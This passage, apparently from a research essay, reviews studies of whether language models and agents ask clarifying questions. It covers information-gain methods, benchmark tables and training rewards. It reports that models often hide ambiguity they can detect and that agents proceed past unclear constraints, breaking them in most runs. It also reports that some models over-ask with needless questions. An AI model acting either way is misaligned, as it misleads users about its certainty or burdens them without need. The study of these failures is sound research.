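| Highest information gain, model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Equal weights did best with all three models, although GPT-4o-mini did almost as well by judgement. The poor results in the last row support the worry about biased probabilities. They could also mean that the probability of an animal's name in a generated list is a bad measure of the model's estimate of how likely that animal is.

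The second test used programming requests. One was for a function that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could return [4, 3, 5] or [3]. The model could propose a test for the user to confirm or reject, or it could supply an input and ask for the correct output, which amounts to having the user label a discriminating query. A reference program answered in place of the user. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that passed hidden tests after four questions.

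| Benchmark and model | Before any questions | Confirm a test: written directly | Confirm a test: highest gain | Give an output: written directly | Give an output: highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | about 46 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | about 71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | about 32 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
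| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | about 36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

On HumanEval, choosing questions by information gain hardly helped GPT-4o-mini. On the harder APPS problems, it added about 12 percentage points with either type of question. Some of this improvement probably came from removing buggy programs rather than resolving ambiguity. Candidate programs can disagree because of a bug or because they interpret the request differently, and the method used each answer as a test and discarded the programs that failed it. The models are also old, so these results don't show how much a 2026 model would gain.

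### How asking can fail

A question can only distinguish between rules that appear among the sampled candidates. Suppose a model would interpret the review prompt as sorting by topic only 2% of the time. The chance that twenty samples all miss that rule is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If all twenty sort by sentiment, every question has an expected gain of zero, so the model won't ask one. Weighting the candidates equally doesn't help, because they all follow the same rule. Kobalczyk and colleagues got more varied animals by requesting a "diverse and representative" set, but a model can't list an interpretation it can't generate.

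If the candidate rules give different labels but are all wrong, the user's answer can mislead the model. Suppose the user's labels record whether a review mentions a price. The model asks about a short, positive restaurant review that mentions no price, and the user answers 0. The model then drops sentiment and becomes more confident in topic and length, which are also wrong. An open question such as "What do the labels record?" avoids this problem because the user can name a rule the model never considered.

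Users may also not know the answer, or get it wrong. If they can answer a 1-bit question only 60% of the time, whichever rule they have in mind, the question yields 0.6 bits on average. The 0.72-bit question is then better if they can always answer it. If they always answer the 1-bit question but make a mistake 10% of the time, it yields about 0.53 bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues left missing and mistaken answers out of their calculations. Their method also turns every answer into a firm requirement, so a single mistake can permanently exclude the right solution.

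Finally, questions take time. Choosing one question in the animal game takes about 125 model calls by the paper's method of counting, compared with one call to write a question directly. Kobalczyk and colleagues consider computation minor compared with the demand on the user's attention, but their experiments treat every question as equally burdensome, and they leave open how to detect ambiguity and when to stop asking. If a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a question takes one, asking is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a wrong answer by more than ten percentage points.

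*CONTRA* (2026) proposes that coding agents ask only questions whose answers would change what the program does. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, asks about points where sampled programs behave differently, but according to *CONTRA* it asks many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA*'s method best balanced finding the necessary questions with avoiding others on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

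### Whether models ask

A model can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without saying so. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked for an answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

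The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from saying "ambiguous" too often. The instruction to answer may have discouraged them from asking. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current.

Newer agents also rarely ask. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses. An agent succeeded if it completed the task and obeyed all the intended constraints, including any that the prompt left out. With full instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time.

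| What was unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Success | Estimated success if someone had replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 0% | 3.2% |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so for the last column Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. This estimate is optimistic because one reply might not supply everything that was missing.

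Agents asked the user most often when they had no goal, perhaps because they could not easily proceed without one. It is easier to proceed with an unclear constraint. When constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but complied with the intended constraints in only 4.7% of runs. They could hardly have obeyed rules that nobody had given them. The 5.8% compliance rate for ambiguous constraints is more worrying, because those prompts did mention a restriction.

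How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. Averaged over harnesses, the models' rates ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model's rate of asking in one product is therefore a poor predictor of its rate in another.

Agents do much better when told to ask. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agents had instructions to clarify the important details with a simulated client before writing any code. The table shows how many of the 100 finished programs passed every test.

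| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking closed more than half the gap for both models. After asking, GPT-6 Astra scored 67, the highest of the nine models, but Li and colleagues did not report its score with full requirements, so it is unclear how many of its failures came from missing information. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, the models described it incorrectly 2.8 to 6.4% of the time.

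The quality of questions also varies. When agents in *LHAW* could consult a simulated user, GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while the Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. The most common fault was putting several questions into one. *CLAIM* (2026) cites two other benchmarks on which models often failed to identify what information was missing from a problem, even though they could solve complete problems. A useful test therefore has to penalise both asking too much and asking too little, as HiL-Bench does according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

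### Training models to ask

Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide their doubts because training rewards responses that human raters find helpful, though they did not test this. Prompting alone may not solve the problem. In Li, Wu and Meng's experiments (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026), prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

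Their training method, CIGAsk, uses separate rewards for the two problems. To teach a model how to ask, it measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer:

log p(correct answer | with the reply) − log p(correct answer | without it).

A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 25% to 75% scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Unlike expected information gain, this score requires the correct answer and the actual reply, so it is available only in training. A second reward, which depends on whether people have labelled the request as ambiguous, teaches the model when to ask. On three question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a larger model trained with the strongest rival method.

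Other researchers reward different qualities. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses checklists of points the model should clarify, and reports more accurate answers and better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which missing details affect success on software tasks and which questions users can answer, then uses these findings to train a model. The paper warns that extra questions waste the user's effort and fill the conversation with irrelevant material.

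The most obvious side effect of such training is that the model asks too many questions, and a test set with many ambiguous requests can hide this. Suppose a trained model asks a clarifying question for 90% of ambiguous requests and 20% of clear ones. If half of all requests are ambiguous, about four in five of its questions are justified. If only one request in ten is ambiguous, two thirds of the same model's questions are unnecessary.

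### Unexpressed and undefined preferences

A question can settle what Armstrong called a preference not yet expressed, but even a good question can't settle a preference that is itself undefined. Suppose someone asks a model to mark which letters in an archive show honourable conduct, and in all the examples the honourable writers kept their word and had good reputations. The next letter is from a man who was disgraced for keeping his word. The user may know at once that they meant integrity, in which case a question would settle the label. Another letter is from a man who killed someone in a duel over an insult. The user may have no settled view on this one, because the old concept of honour included both integrity and vengeance.

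Expected information gain assumes that the user already has a rule that fixes the answer to every question. If the user decides about the duel on a whim, the formula may still count the reply as a full bit, even though the reply is a poor predictor of how they would judge the next duel. The model could check for this by asking about a similar case in different words. Conflicting answers would suggest that the preference is undefined. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence that it is settled, since people often stick to what they have just said.

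A question can also lead someone to form a preference. Kobalczyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' questions raised considerations that users had not anticipated. This is useful, but it gives the wording of the question more influence over the result. A model that asked only whether the duellist had protected his reputation might get a different answer from one that also mentioned the dead man. Armstrong advises caution when a goal splinters, which for the archive could mean leaving the duellist's letter unmarked and telling the user why.

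The experiments with programs and agents mostly avoid this difficulty, because the correct answer exists before the agent asks. Kobalczyk and colleagues used a reference program, and the simulated clients in *SWE-Clar* had the complete requirements. A real client who has never considered which cancellations deserve a refund has no existing answer to consult.
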